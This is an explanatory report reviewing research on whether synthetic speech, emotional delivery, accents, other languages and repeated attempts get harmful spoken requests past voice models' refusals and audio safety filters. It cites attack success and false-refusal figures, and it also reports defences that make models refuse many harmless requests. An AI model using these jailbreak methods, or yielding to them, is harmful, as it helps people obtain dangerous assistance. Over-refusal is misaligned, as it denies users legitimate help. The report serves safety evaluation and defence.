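# Whether voice models and audio safety filters resist harmful requests made in synthetic speech

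## How speech reaches a voice model and where it is checked

A voice model is a language model that accepts speech as input. Research papers also call it a large audio-language model or a spoken-language model. OpenAI and Google both offer voice models that hold spoken conversations, and developers are putting them into phone lines, cars and household devices. Like a text chatbot, a voice model should refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a fraud or a weapon, and developers usually add filters to catch some of the requests it fails to refuse.

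Much of this protection was first developed for text. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *JALMBench*, a large benchmark of attacks on voice models, that developers typically attach audio components to a language model that already has safety training, and that the resulting voice model only partly inherits this training. Text-to-speech software has made it easy to produce a spoken request in almost any voice, accent or mood. This report examines whether such synthetic speech gets harmful requests past the refusals and the filters.

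The harm in a request lies mostly in its words, and a synthetic voice can say exactly the words a person would, but the audio signal is different. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) processed human and synthetic speech with Emotion2vec, a network that turns audio into numbers for recognising emotion. A simple linear classifier trained on those numbers separated synthetic from human speech with 99.8% accuracy. A safety system that works on similar numbers could therefore treat the two differently, even where a listener would notice no difference. Whether it does so depends partly on its design.

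### From sound to answer

Suppose that someone asks a voice assistant, angrily, how to get into a neighbour's email account.

In a cascaded system, speech recognition software transcribes the request, a language model receives only the text, and a third program reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* calls this a chained pipeline and recommends it to those who want to inspect or change the text between stages. A caller's accent or anger can affect the answer only if it causes a transcription error or shows in the choice of words. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this loss of information also matters in ordinary use, since sarcasm, for example, often depends on intonation. Cascades also add delay, and a mistake at one stage carries over to the next.

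An end-to-end system gives the language model a representation of the sound itself. GPT-4o works this way, with one neural network processing all inputs and outputs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Many research models combine separate components instead. A speech encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, and a small adapter shortens that sequence and maps it into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model receives the resulting vectors alongside any written instructions.

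The encoder can leave those vectors as they are, as continuous features, or replace each one with an entry from a fixed list. The entries are discrete units called speech tokens, and each stands for a fraction of a second of speech (0.08 seconds in GLM-4-Voice, one of the models that Peng and colleagues tested). This replacement loses detail. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) compared the two under the same conditions on tasks from speech recognition to emotion recognition, and continuous features generally did better.

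Tokens preserve more or less of the voice depending on how they are produced. Some developers derive them from networks that represent speech sounds, and these phonetic tokens drop much of what identifies the speaker. Others take them from audio compression systems, which are built to reconstruct the original recording, so these codec tokens keep the speaker's identity and fine acoustic detail. Knowing that a model uses tokens is therefore not enough to tell whether the caller's voice can influence it, though Peng and colleagues did measure safety differences between encoder designs.

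A model also does not necessarily use the information its encoder keeps. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) paired each of three open end-to-end models with a cascade built around the same language model, so that differences in reasoning ability would not affect the comparison. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade when sorting news stories by topic. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio and its cascade agreed less, scoring 0.54 when judging whether a film review was positive. On recognising emotion in television dialogue, where access to the sound ought to help, the three open models scored between 30% and 44%, while a cascade working from the transcript alone scored 52%.

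Billa concludes that such models are expensive cascades in most current uses. But the tests covered ordinary classification tasks. A model that ignores anger when labelling emotions might still answer an angry request differently, and only tests with harmful requests can show whether it does.

### Three places to stop a harmful request

Three checks can stop a harmful request. An input filter may block it before the model answers, the model may refuse, or an output filter may block the reply. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes defended systems in the same terms.

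A transcript filter checks the text of what someone said, while a sound-based filter checks the audio or an encoder's representation of it. Transcript filters suit cascaded systems, which already produce text, and OpenAI's developer guide lists policy checks before the reply as one reason to choose this design. In an end-to-end system, the developer has to create a transcript for the filter. Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* reported that OpenAI did this for GPT-4o, running its existing text moderation over transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's. This is practical, but the model works from the audio, so anything the transcript gets wrong or leaves out reaches it unchecked.

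More recent systems have to check speech while it is still going on. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, so a turn may have no clear end at which to run a filter. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation. When these checks detect possibly unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. GPT-Live-1 also passes harder work to other models, whose own safety training then applies to that part of the answer.

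A synthetic voice could matter at one checkpoint and not at another. It should not affect an input filter that checks a transcript, as long as the transcription comes out the same. It is more likely to affect a filter that analyzes sound. If developers trained that filter on human recordings, using it on synthetic speech creates a domain shift, which is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it processes in use. The voice can affect an output filter that checks only the text of the reply only by changing what the model answers. The effect on the model's own refusals is the hardest to predict, for the reasons that Billa's results suggest.

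### How text-to-speech makes a voice

Recent text-to-speech systems typically work in three stages. *TTSonic* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) details one that ByteDance published in November 2026.

First, a language model reads the text and predicts speech tokens one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. TTSonic's developers started from a text model, Qwen3.5, and added the speech tokens to its vocabulary. The system picks one of 16,384 possible tokens for every 40 milliseconds of speech. The sequence encodes the words and much of the delivery, such as rhythm and intonation.

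The second stage turns the tokens into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The usual kind is a mel-spectrogram, which spaces the bands roughly as human hearing does. TTSonic uses flow matching for this stage, which starts from random noise and gradually moves it towards a plausible spectrogram. This stage also receives the speaker's identity as a list of 192 numbers, computed from a reference recording or generated from a written description of a voice.

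A spectrogram records magnitudes but leaves out the exact timing of the waves, known as phase. The third stage, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a full waveform that can be played as sound. *Real-Time Streaming Mel Vocoding with Generative Flow Matching* (Welker, Peer and Gerkmann, 2025) describes this task as inverting the spectrogram. For a three-second request, TTSonic predicts 75 tokens, expands them into 150 spectrogram frames and produces 72,000 audio samples.

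Zhang and colleagues designed the system so that a user can set the speaker with a reference recording and separately set the delivery with a written instruction. This lets researchers vary the emotion while keeping the words and the speaker fixed, but an attacker can also use it to try the same request with many different emotions.

Not every system follows this scheme. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026) predicts continuous vectors instead of tokens before it makes a spectrogram, and *Voxtral TTS* (2026) predicts codec tokens instead of a spectrogram. Such choices leave traces in the audio. In the Emotion2vec experiment, a linear classifier could also identify the vocoder behind a clip about 96% of the time, and Ge and colleagues attributed most of the trouble that synthetic speech causes for emotion recognition to the token-prediction stage. Because synthetic speech varies somewhat between generators,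 a filter that works on speech from one may not work on speech from another.

Speech-to-speech models take speech as input and produce speech themselves. *FlexiSLM* (2026), for example, predicts speech tokens as its reply, then uses the same two final stages, spectrogram and vocoder. Other models generate text and speech tokens together, which tends to improve the content of their output. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is a commercial speech-to-speech model that Google DeepMind (2026) describes as responding to continuous audio with immediate spoken replies.

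Text-to-speech gives the user more control than a speech-to-speech model does. The user supplies the exact words and can often specify the emotion. A speech-to-speech model composes the words itself, and Ge and colleagues needed several turns of conversation to get strong emotion from one. Text-to-speech is therefore the more obvious tool for preparing a harmful spoken request. Speech-to-speech models matter more as targets of such requests and as sources of spoken replies that also need checking.

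### Two rates for one filter

Researchers call an input a jailbreak if someone built it to make a model answer a request that the model should refuse. The usual measure of jailbreaks is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that receive a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests tested}}$$

Researchers usually use another language model to judge which answers are harmful. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o score every answer from 1 (safest) to 5 and counted a score of 4 or more as a successful attack. People who checked 180 of these judgements almost always agreed with them. Other papers use different judges and thresholds, so small differences between papers' success rates mean little.

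The second measure concerns harmless requests. Feng and colleagues call it the benign refusal rate; a more common name is the false refusal rate:

$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks}}{\text{all harmless requests tested}}$$

In a hypothetical test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, a system that gives harmful answers to 30 of the harmful requests and refuses 10 of the harmless ones has an attack success rate of 15% and a false refusal rate of 5%. If adding a filter changes those counts to 8 and 50, the attack success rate falls to 4%, but the false refusal rate rises to 25%.

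Neither the attack success rate nor the false refusal rate is enough to judge a defence, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Working defences also face a trade-off between the two. Feng and colleagues tested a guard called VoiceShield in front of ten open models, on plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack. It cut the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 16.5%, but false refusals rose from 17.1% to 30.7%. A system prompt telling the models to be careful brought the attack success rate down to 6.4%, but the models then refused 46.1% of harmless requests.

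Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one request in a thousand is harmful, VoiceShield's measured rates imply about 80 more attacks stopped and about 136,000 more harmless requests refused per million requests. Everyday requests are probably easier to tell from harmful ones than benchmark prompts are, so there would be fewer false refusals in practice. But when so few requests are harmful, even a modest rise in false refusals can make a filter impractical.

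### Source, delivery and repeated attempts

When a harmful request in a synthetic voice succeeds, there are at least three possible reasons, and studies often run them together.

A harmful request made in synthetic speech might succeed for three reasons. First, the model or filter may respond differently because a machine produced the speech. Second, it may respond to the delivery, meaning pitch, loudness, pace, emotion and voice quality. People can vary their delivery too, so an effect of an angry or hurried tone would not show that synthetic speech itself is dangerous. Third, the attacker may succeed through persistence, because text-to-speech makes it easy to produce hundreds of versions of a request and only one needs to work. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that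 firmly refuses one version will tend to refuse the next, but the calculation illustrates how much repetition alone can raise a success rate.

One attack that Feng and colleagues tested generates synthetic versions of a request that differ in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. The attack counts as a success if any version works. This is a fair measure of what a determined attacker can do, but it cannot separate the effects of synthetic speech, delivery and the number of attempts.

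To separate source from delivery, researchers need matched-text comparisons, in which the words stay the same and only the voice or the delivery changes. Without matched text, even a large gap can mislead. In OpenAI's tests, its older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.90 for safety on mental-health recordings from real users and 0.57 on synthetic mental-health prompts. This gap doesn't show that the synthetic voice caused the lower score, because OpenAI wrote the synthetic prompts from its safety policies to target difficult edge cases. OpenAI warns that the two sets test different risks.

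Whether models treat synthetic and human voices alike also affects how far to trust the rest of the evidence. Researchers mostly test with synthetic speech because recording people is slow and expensive. Peng and colleagues generated their basic set of 246 spoken requests with Google's text-to-speech service and had six people record only a subset. OpenAI likewise advises developers to test voice agents first with synthetic speech, because it is easy to repeat exactly, and then with human recordings. If models respond differently to the two kinds of voice, many published safety figures apply only to synthetic speech.

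## The same request in a human and in a synthetic voice

Synthetic speech by itself does not seem to weaken a model's refusals. In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues compared harmful requests in a synthetic voice with the same requests spoken by people and found almost no difference in how often they succeeded. Across 12 voice models, the average attack success rate was 22.1% with the benchmark's default synthetic voice and 21.5% with human speakers.

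This near-null result comes from one study with six speakers, and the averages conceal some large differences between models.

### The JALMBench comparison

Peng and colleagues took their requests from four existing collections of harmful text prompts. They removed near-duplicates and prompts that were not really harmful, which left 246 requests on seven topics, including illegal acts, misinformation and hate. The requests average about 12 words, and in this comparison they contain no role-play or other trick. Ten of the 12 models are open models that researchers can run themselves. The other two, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are commercial, and their developers have since released newer models.

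The default voice was a gender-neutral US English voice from Google's text-to-speech service. The researchers also produced every request with three other synthesizers: F5-TTS, MMS-TTS and SpeechT5. They recruited six PhD students to record the requests, a man and a woman from each of three groups (Chinese, Indian and White American). According to the paper's main text, the students recorded only a subset of the requests, but according to the more detailed appendix, each recorded all 246, which would make 1,476 recordings. The researchers promised not to publish the recordings, so nobody else can repeat the test on newer models with the same human voices.

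Checks mostly supported GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. Two other language models judged 1,080 of the same answers, and agreement among the three was 0.913, where 1 is perfect. The people who checked a sample considered three answers safe that GPT-4o had labelled harmful. Errors at that rate could exceed the gap between 22.1% and 21.5%, but GPT-4o read only the text of each answer, so its errors are unlikely to favour either kind of voice.

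The table gives the attack success rate of each model, in percent. The British accent is also synthetic, from Google's service.

| Model | Default synthetic voice | Three other synthesizers | Synthetic British accent | Human speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 19.5–22.0 | 26.8 | 21.0 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 27.2–34.0 | 39.8 | 26.9 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4 | 24.8–25.2 | 28.5 | 25.3 |
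| SALMONN | 38.6 | 37.8–39.0 | 19.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 6.9–7.7 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 56.5–61.0 | 58.9 | 57.5 |
| DiVA | 7.7 | 7.7–8.5 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0 | 13.0–13.4 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5 | 40.2–42.3 | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 13.8–14.2 | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 3.3–4.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7 | 6.1–8.1 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
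| Average | 22.1 | 21.9–22.8 | 22.1 | 21.5 |

Ten of the 12 models gave slightly fewer harmful answers to people than to the default voice. For six of those ten, the difference was less than half a percentage point, and one request out of 246 equals 0.4 points. Only SALMONN and VITA-1.5 had harmful-answer rates for human speech that were more than half a point outside their range for the four synthesizers. SALMONN gave harmful answers to about a dozen fewer requests when people spoke them, and VITA-1.5 to about five more. Without SALMONN, the gap between the two averages shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.2.

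Peng and colleagues give GLM-4-Voice's rate with the default voice as 26.4% where they compare voices and as 19.5% where they compare speech with text. This is why the paper contains two averages for that voice, 22.1% and 21.5%. The 26.4% rate looks more plausible, since GLM-4-Voice scored between 24.8% and 26.4% with every other American-accented synthetic voice. If 19.5% is correct, the average for the default voice equals the average for people. Either way, using the synthetic voice instead of a human one raises the average by no more than a fraction of a percentage point.

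### How much six speakers can show

The test can rule out a large, general effect. If a synthetic voice doubled the attack success rate of most models, the human average would have been near 11%. Chance also plays a smaller part than the small number of speakers suggests, because every voice spoke the same 246 requests and the models always picked the most likely next word, so their answers could not vary at random.

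Six people cannot represent the range of human voices, though. If a model responded differently to 39% of people because of their voices, a random group of six would still include none of those people about 5% of the time. Peng and colleagues also report only the average over the six, so a much higher rate for one speaker and a much lower rate for another could have cancelled out.

The human and synthetic voices also differed in accent. The default synthetic voice had an American accent, while four of the six human speakers came from the Chinese and Indian groups. SALMONN's rate was 35.8% with a synthetic Indian accent and 34.6% with an Australian one, both close to the 33.5% it had with people. SALMONN appeared to refuse people more often, but this may be a response to accent. Accent would not explain the result for VITA-1.5, whose rate fell with all three synthetic accents but rose with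 people.

A sharper test would keep the speaker the same. Researchers could record a person and have a clone of that person's voice say the same words, or use voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording but keeps its words and timing. Peng and colleagues did neither for their human comparison. Their synthetic requests also started from text-to-speech, so the result may not extend to audio from speech-to-speech models, which can differ in rhythm and emotion.

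In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's refusals varied with the speaker's voice. It ran a set of safety conversations in three of its own system voices and in 27 voices based on samples from English speakers from many countries, and found no variation. The system card calls the second group human voices, but OpenAI's text-to-speech system, Voice Engine, spoke the prompts in both groups. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o treated many synthetic voices alike, but not how it would have treated the original speakers. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of voices so that its behaviour would not depend on the speaker. Models without such training may be less consistent.

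### Accents, synthetic and real

In JALMBench, the accent of the synthetic voice had a large effect on some models but little effect on the average. The average attack success rate was 22.1% with both the default American accent and a British one. But with the British accent, Spirit LM's rate rose from 27.2% to 39.8%, and SALMONN's fell from 38.6% to 19.1%. Spirit LM's rate also rose with Indian and Australian accents, to 38.6% and 40.2%, while the average across all models rose only slightly, to 24.5% and 23.8%.

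The particular synthetic voice mattered as well as the accent. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 7.3% of requests in Google's neutral American voice and to 15.4% in each of the male and female ones. The three other synthesizers and the human speakers all produced rates close to 7%, so gender is an unlikely explanation. Something about those two Google voices seems to have doubled the rate. For this model, the choice among Google's voices made far more difference than whether the speaker was human or synthetic.

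Peng and colleagues conclude that voice has minimal impact on attack success. That fairly describes the averages, but a developer building on Spirit LM or Qwen2-Audio should not rely on it.

The large swings may not be typical of today's models. Peng and colleagues also gave the models a spoken quiz with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Spirit LM scored 9.7% and SALMONN 2.6%, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. A model that barely follows spoken questions may react erratically to any change in the sound, and it may fail to answer a harmful request simply because it has not understood it. The two commercial models scored 87% or more, and their attack success rates were also steadier. GPT-4o-Audio stayed between 3.2% and 4.1% in every English voice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash between 4.1% and 8.1%. Qwen2-Audio's results are harder to attribute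 to poor comprehension, since it scored 44.2% on the quiz.

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, also found accent effects with synthetic speech. They synthesized the same harmful requests in six accents and measured how much the severity of the answers differed between accents. In Phi-4-Multimodal, an open model from Microsoft, severity differed most between African accents and English and American ones. In Qwen2-Audio, it differed most between Indian accents and American or Australian ones.

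A synthetic accent may differ from a real one, however. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, tested real accents with a benchmark called RedVox. They asked 52 volunteers, all researchers, to record harmful statements in English, French, Italian, Spanish or German. A statement might declare an intention to commit a crime or express a stereotype about a group. Each volunteer then typed a short follow-up, such as a request for advice or agreement, so the model received the harmful statement as human speech and the follow-up as text. Savoldi and colleagues chose this format because models often misunderstand speech-only requests.

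They tested eight models. The newest include GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026 (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*), and two versions of Gemini 3.1. They used another language model, GPT-5.5, to sort the answers into four classes: safe, controversial, unsafe, and "safe by accident", which means that the answer was harmless but responded to something the speaker had not asked.

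Of the 18 people who recorded in English, five were native speakers and 13 were not. Six of the eight models did significantly worse, in the statistical sense, with the non-native speakers, but the effect was negligible in three of them, small in Gemma 4 and Voxtral, and medium only in GPT-Realtime-2. GPT-Realtime-2 misunderstood non-native speakers more often, so it gave them more answers that were safe by accident. This is a problem for those speakers, but it doesn't help an attacker. Differences between men and women were significant in only two models, and went in opposite directions.

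Savoldi and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on synthesized accents, which had reported strong effects. The difference may be partly because synthesizers exaggerate accents or add artefacts. It may also be because the models are newer, or because the typed question helps them interpret the audio. RedVox has no synthetic version of the same statements, so it cannot show which explanation is right or provide a second measurement of the difference between human and synthetic voices. It does provide evidence that current models still give unsafe answers to plain requests in human voices. Across all its formats, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 1.1% for GPT-Realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral.

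### Other languages

Changing the language affected the results far more than changing the voice. Peng and colleagues translated their requests into nine languages and synthesized them as speech. The average attack success rate was 22.1% in English, 18.9% in Chinese, 13.3% in French and 6.5% in Russian, the lowest of the nine. In RedVox, by contrast, models gave unsafe answers less often in English (5.1%) than in the other four languages (10.0%).

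The two results can be reconciled. A model that does not understand Russian cannot give useful help with a crime in Russian, and JALMBench counts this as a failed attack. Peng and colleagues suspect that a lack of non-English training data explains the drop. Savoldi and colleagues tested only models that support all five of their languages, and they counted such accidental safety separately. They found that a model can understand a language well but refuse less reliably in it, and parts of JALMBench show the same pattern. Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese and 25.2% in Korean, and VITA-1.5's rose from 14.6% to 31.7% in Chinese.

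Translation replaces every word of a request, so neither result compares the same text in different voices. Both are better evidence about safety training in different languages than about voices. But text-to-speech does let people who speak only one language exploit differences between languages, because software can now translate a request and pronounce it.

### Speech compared with text

Many papers report that voice models are less safe when a request arrives as speech than when it arrives as text. The speech in these comparisons is usually synthetic, but JALMBench suggests that the gap also appears with human voices. The attack success rate averaged 17.0% for typed requests, 21.5% for the default synthetic voice (using the lower figure for GLM-4-Voice), and 21.5% for human speakers.

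The size of the gap varied widely between models. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones, and VITA-1.0 went from 12.6% to 41.5%. Spirit LM and SpeechGPT were safer with speech, probably because they understood it poorly. Spirit LM's rate fell from 56.1% to 27.2%. In each of the other eight models, speech raised the rate modestly, by 1.7 points on average, or by 2.5 points using the higher figure for GLM-4-Voice. GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to two typed requests and eight spoken ones. The extreme increases in a few models have more to do with how their developers connected the audio to the language model.

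OpenAI reported similar results for GPT-4o. When it converted its text safety tests to speech, the share of safe answers fell from 95% to 93%. The model correctly answered 81% of harmless requests in text and 82% in speech.

Aloufi and colleagues found a larger gap. They gave Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio 1,400 harmful prompts from 14 categories, both as text and as speech in a single synthetic voice, an American woman's. They excluded spoken prompts that the model had not understood. Of the remaining spoken prompts, about 10% succeeded with Phi-4-Multimodal and 11.4% with Qwen2-Audio. Their measure of how much safety deteriorates from text to speech was 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% for Qwen2-Audio.

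Aloufi and colleagues' result for Qwen2-Audio is hard to reconcile with JALMBench, where the model's attack success rate was 6.9% with text and 7.3% with speech. The two studies used different requests and different counting rules. Aloufi and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if it gave risky information along with a warning. Leaving out misunderstood prompts also raises the rate for speech, because those prompts rarely get a harmful answer. A greater weakness is that their judge gave the same safety label as a human annotator only 68% of the time. These problems make the size of their result less trustworthy than its direction.

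RedVox complicates all of these comparisons because the mere presence of an audio input, even without speech, seems to make open models' refusals less reliable. Savoldi and colleagues also gave the models fully typed requests, either alone or with a recording of only silence or background noise. Adding the silent recording multiplied the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer by about 1.7, although the text was the same. When a person spoke the harmful statement, the odds were about 2.6 times those for text alone. Much of the apparent effect of speech therefore occurs without anybody speaking, at least in the open models, where the pattern was clearest.

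Added silence may have affected JALMBench's results for text. Six of its models require audio with every request, so Peng and colleagues attached a second of silence to the typed versions. If silence weakens refusals in those models too, their rates for text are too high, and the real gap between text and speech is wider than the reported one (17.0% against 21.5%). The comparison between human and synthetic voices does not have this problem, because both used speech.

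### Why most safety tests use synthetic speech

Aloufi and colleagues say they synthesized all their speech because no existing collection of real recordings combined good sound quality, precise labels for harmful content and a balanced range of speakers. In natural recordings, the speaker, accent, emotion and room also vary together, so it is difficult to tell which of them changed a model's answer. A synthesizer lets researchers change one at a time.

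The alternative to synthetic speech is to record people saying harmful things, which many are reluctant to do. In a questionnaire that Savoldi and colleagues gave their volunteers after the RedVox recordings, 56.4% said that speaking a harmful prompt definitely made them feel more responsible for it than writing one, and 61.5% were uncomfortable with releasing such recordings. Many feared that somebody might recognize their voice. Only half of the 52 volunteers agreed to publication, which cut the public dataset from 6,118 entries to 3,414. Nearly half wanted technology to anonymize their voices, but such tools usually resynthesize the speech in a different voice, which would make the recordings partly synthetic.

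Developers face the same difficulty, and many publish no safety tests. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 models that accept speech and follow open-ended instructions. Only 11 reported a safety evaluation with enough detail to tell which languages it covered, and only three of those evaluations included languages other than English.

OpenAI is unusually open about testing with synthetic speech in its system card for GPT-4o. It converted existing text tests into speech with Voice Engine so that it could reuse large datasets and the tools for scoring them. Text-to-speech handles code and equations badly, however, and such tests can miss the varied intonations, background noise and other people talking that come with real use. These omissions may matter for safety, because OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o refused less reliably when the audio was of low quality or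 contained noise or echoes. Human speech entered the testing through more than 100 outside testers who looked for failures, using the ordinary phone app in the final phase. But that kind of testing finds individual problems and does not produce a rate to compare with the one from synthetic speech.

Clean synthetic speech can therefore make a system look better than it is. *From Text to Voice* (2026), a study of whether voice agents call the right software tools, describes synthesized audio as an "optimistic deployment proxy" and recommends it as an early check before tests with real calls. It is less clear whether synthetic speech makes a system look more or less safe. Clear speech helps a model understand a request, which can help it either recognize the harm or answer more competently.

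By July 2026, when OpenAI published its system card for GPT-Live-1, it was testing with both users' recordings and synthetic prompts. Internal and outside testers also tried childlike voices, impersonation and altered audio. Because the recordings and the synthetic prompts contain different requests, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the voice, but it shows how much conclusions can depend on the choice of test.

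Averaged over the six categories of harm that appear in both sets, the older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.89 on real recordings and 0.72 on synthetic prompts, where 1 would mean that every answer was safe. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.93 on real recordings and 0.94 on synthetic prompts, so nearly all of the measured improvement was on the synthetic prompts. For users' emotional reliance on the model, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real recordings, a drop that was not statistically significant. OpenAI attributes such differences to the content of the conversations, because real users are more ambiguous, talk for longer and are more persistent. It warns that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real users.

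## How tone and pace change refusals

In JALMBench, whether a person or a synthesizer spoke a harmful request made almost no difference on average. The speaker's delivery may matter more. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, report that Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests in a neutral synthetic voice and to 38 of the same 95 in a panicked one. But an earlier study tested the same model with angry and fearful speech and found almost no effect. Delivery changes how some models respond, but the size of the effect varies greatly between studies, and nobody has yet explained why.

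### The same words in six deliveries

For their test, PJ-Break, Qian and Li took 100 harmful requests from existing collections of text prompts and had a commercial text-to-speech system speak each one in six ways: neutral, panicked, angry, fast, whispered and commanding. They then dropped five requests, three because a transcript did not match the intended words closely enough, one for poor sound and one as a duplicate. They set every recording to the same overall loudness.

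Three automatic judges assessed the answers: the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and a program that looks for keywords. An answer counted as harmful only if at least two judges classed it as harmful and it had substantial content beyond any refusal. Three people also labelled 200 of the answers. Agreement between their majority view and the automatic verdict, corrected for chance, was 0.76.

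The table gives the results for Qwen2-Audio, with one attempt per request in each delivery.

| Delivery | Harmful answers (of 95) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding (different speaker) | 29 | 30.5% |
| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |
| At least one of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

Typed requests also succeeded 4 times. The gap between the neutral voice and each of the others is far too large to be chance, and it can't be due to repeated tries because each delivery had only one attempt.

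No single change in the sound seems to explain the whole pattern. The panicked and angry voices were faster than the neutral one, but the whispered and commanding voices were slower and still succeeded about seven times as often as the neutral voice. Fast speech, which has no obvious emotion, succeeded nearly as often as angry speech.

### Why six attempts are not six separate chances

Suppose that the six deliveries had succeeded or failed independently of each other. The chance that a request survives all six is then the product of the six failure rates, so the share that falls to at least one is

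$$1-\frac{91}{95}\times\frac{57}{95}\times\frac{60}{95}\times\frac{63}{95}\times\frac{66}{95}\times\frac{67}{95}\approx 0.88$$

At that rate, about 84 of the 95 requests would have succeeded at least once. Only 44 did, so the successes must cluster on the same requests. The six deliveries produced 166 harmful answers, an average of nearly four for each of those 44 requests. The panicked voice alone succeeded on 38 of the 44, so the other five deliveries added only six.

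Clustering occurs because requests differ in how firmly a model refuses them. If request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the expected share of $n$ requests that succeed at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If every request had a 40% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 95% of requests would succeed at least once in six attempts. If half the requests had an 80% chance and the other half had none, the average for a single attempt would still be 40%, but only 50% of requests would succeed at least once in six attempts. The results for Qwen2-Audio look much more like the second case.

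*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect over larger numbers of attempts. For any one task, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. A collection with many very hard tasks improves more slowly, following a power law, because the tasks that remain are increasingly the hard ones. The paper applies this to Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that tries many random variations of a request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that the slow improvement becomes exponential if the number of attempts is large enough. A request that is refused six times may therefore still succeed after thousands of attempts. However, when Qian and Li tried Best-of-N on Qwen2-Audio with about 7,000 variations of each request, its success rate was only 41.0%.

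Trying many versions of a request can still greatly help an attacker. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made 32 altered versions of each of 262 spoken requests by combining changes to the voice, emphasis, speed and background noise. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 13.3% of the unaltered requests, but to 48.8% when every altered version was tried. The share rose from 31.6% to 85.1% for SALMONN and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio. If each version had an independent 13.3% chance of success against Qwen2-Audio, nearly 99% of the requests would have succeeded at least once. The actual share was about half that because the successes were concentrated on the same requests.

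### Limits of the PJ-Break comparison

The GPT-4o results are much weaker evidence about the effect of delivery than the Qwen2-Audio results. Qian and Li report that 15 of the 95 requests succeeded in at least one of six attempts, but they don't give separate counts for each delivery. Their success rate for a single neutral attempt is 2.1%. At that rate, six independent neutral attempts per request would produce at least one success for about 12% of the requests, or 11 of the 95. The number would probably be lower, since some requests are likely to succeed repeatedly, but measuring the difference would require six neutral attempts per request.

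The same problem affects Gemini 2.0 Flash and SALMONN. Qian and Li compare the models' six-attempt rates, 21.2% and 39.8%, with much lower rates for single plain attempts. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 95, so neither can be a simple share of that set.

Qian and Li's comparison of tone and wording also appears to give the emotional voice more attempts than the neutral voice. They added urgent, angry or authoritative phrases to the requests and tested the results on Qwen2-Audio. Emotional wording in a neutral voice succeeded 11 times, neutral wording in an emotional voice 44 times, and emotional wording in an emotional voice 48 times. They conclude that delivery matters more than emotional wording. But 44 is also the number of requests that succeeded in at least one of the six deliveries, and no single delivery succeeded that often. The emotional voice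 therefore seems to have had six attempts per request, compared with one for the neutral voice.

The single-attempt counts are a fairer basis for comparison. They range from 28 to 38 for the five altered deliveries, still above the 11 for emotional wording, so the conclusion probably holds, though the difference is smaller.

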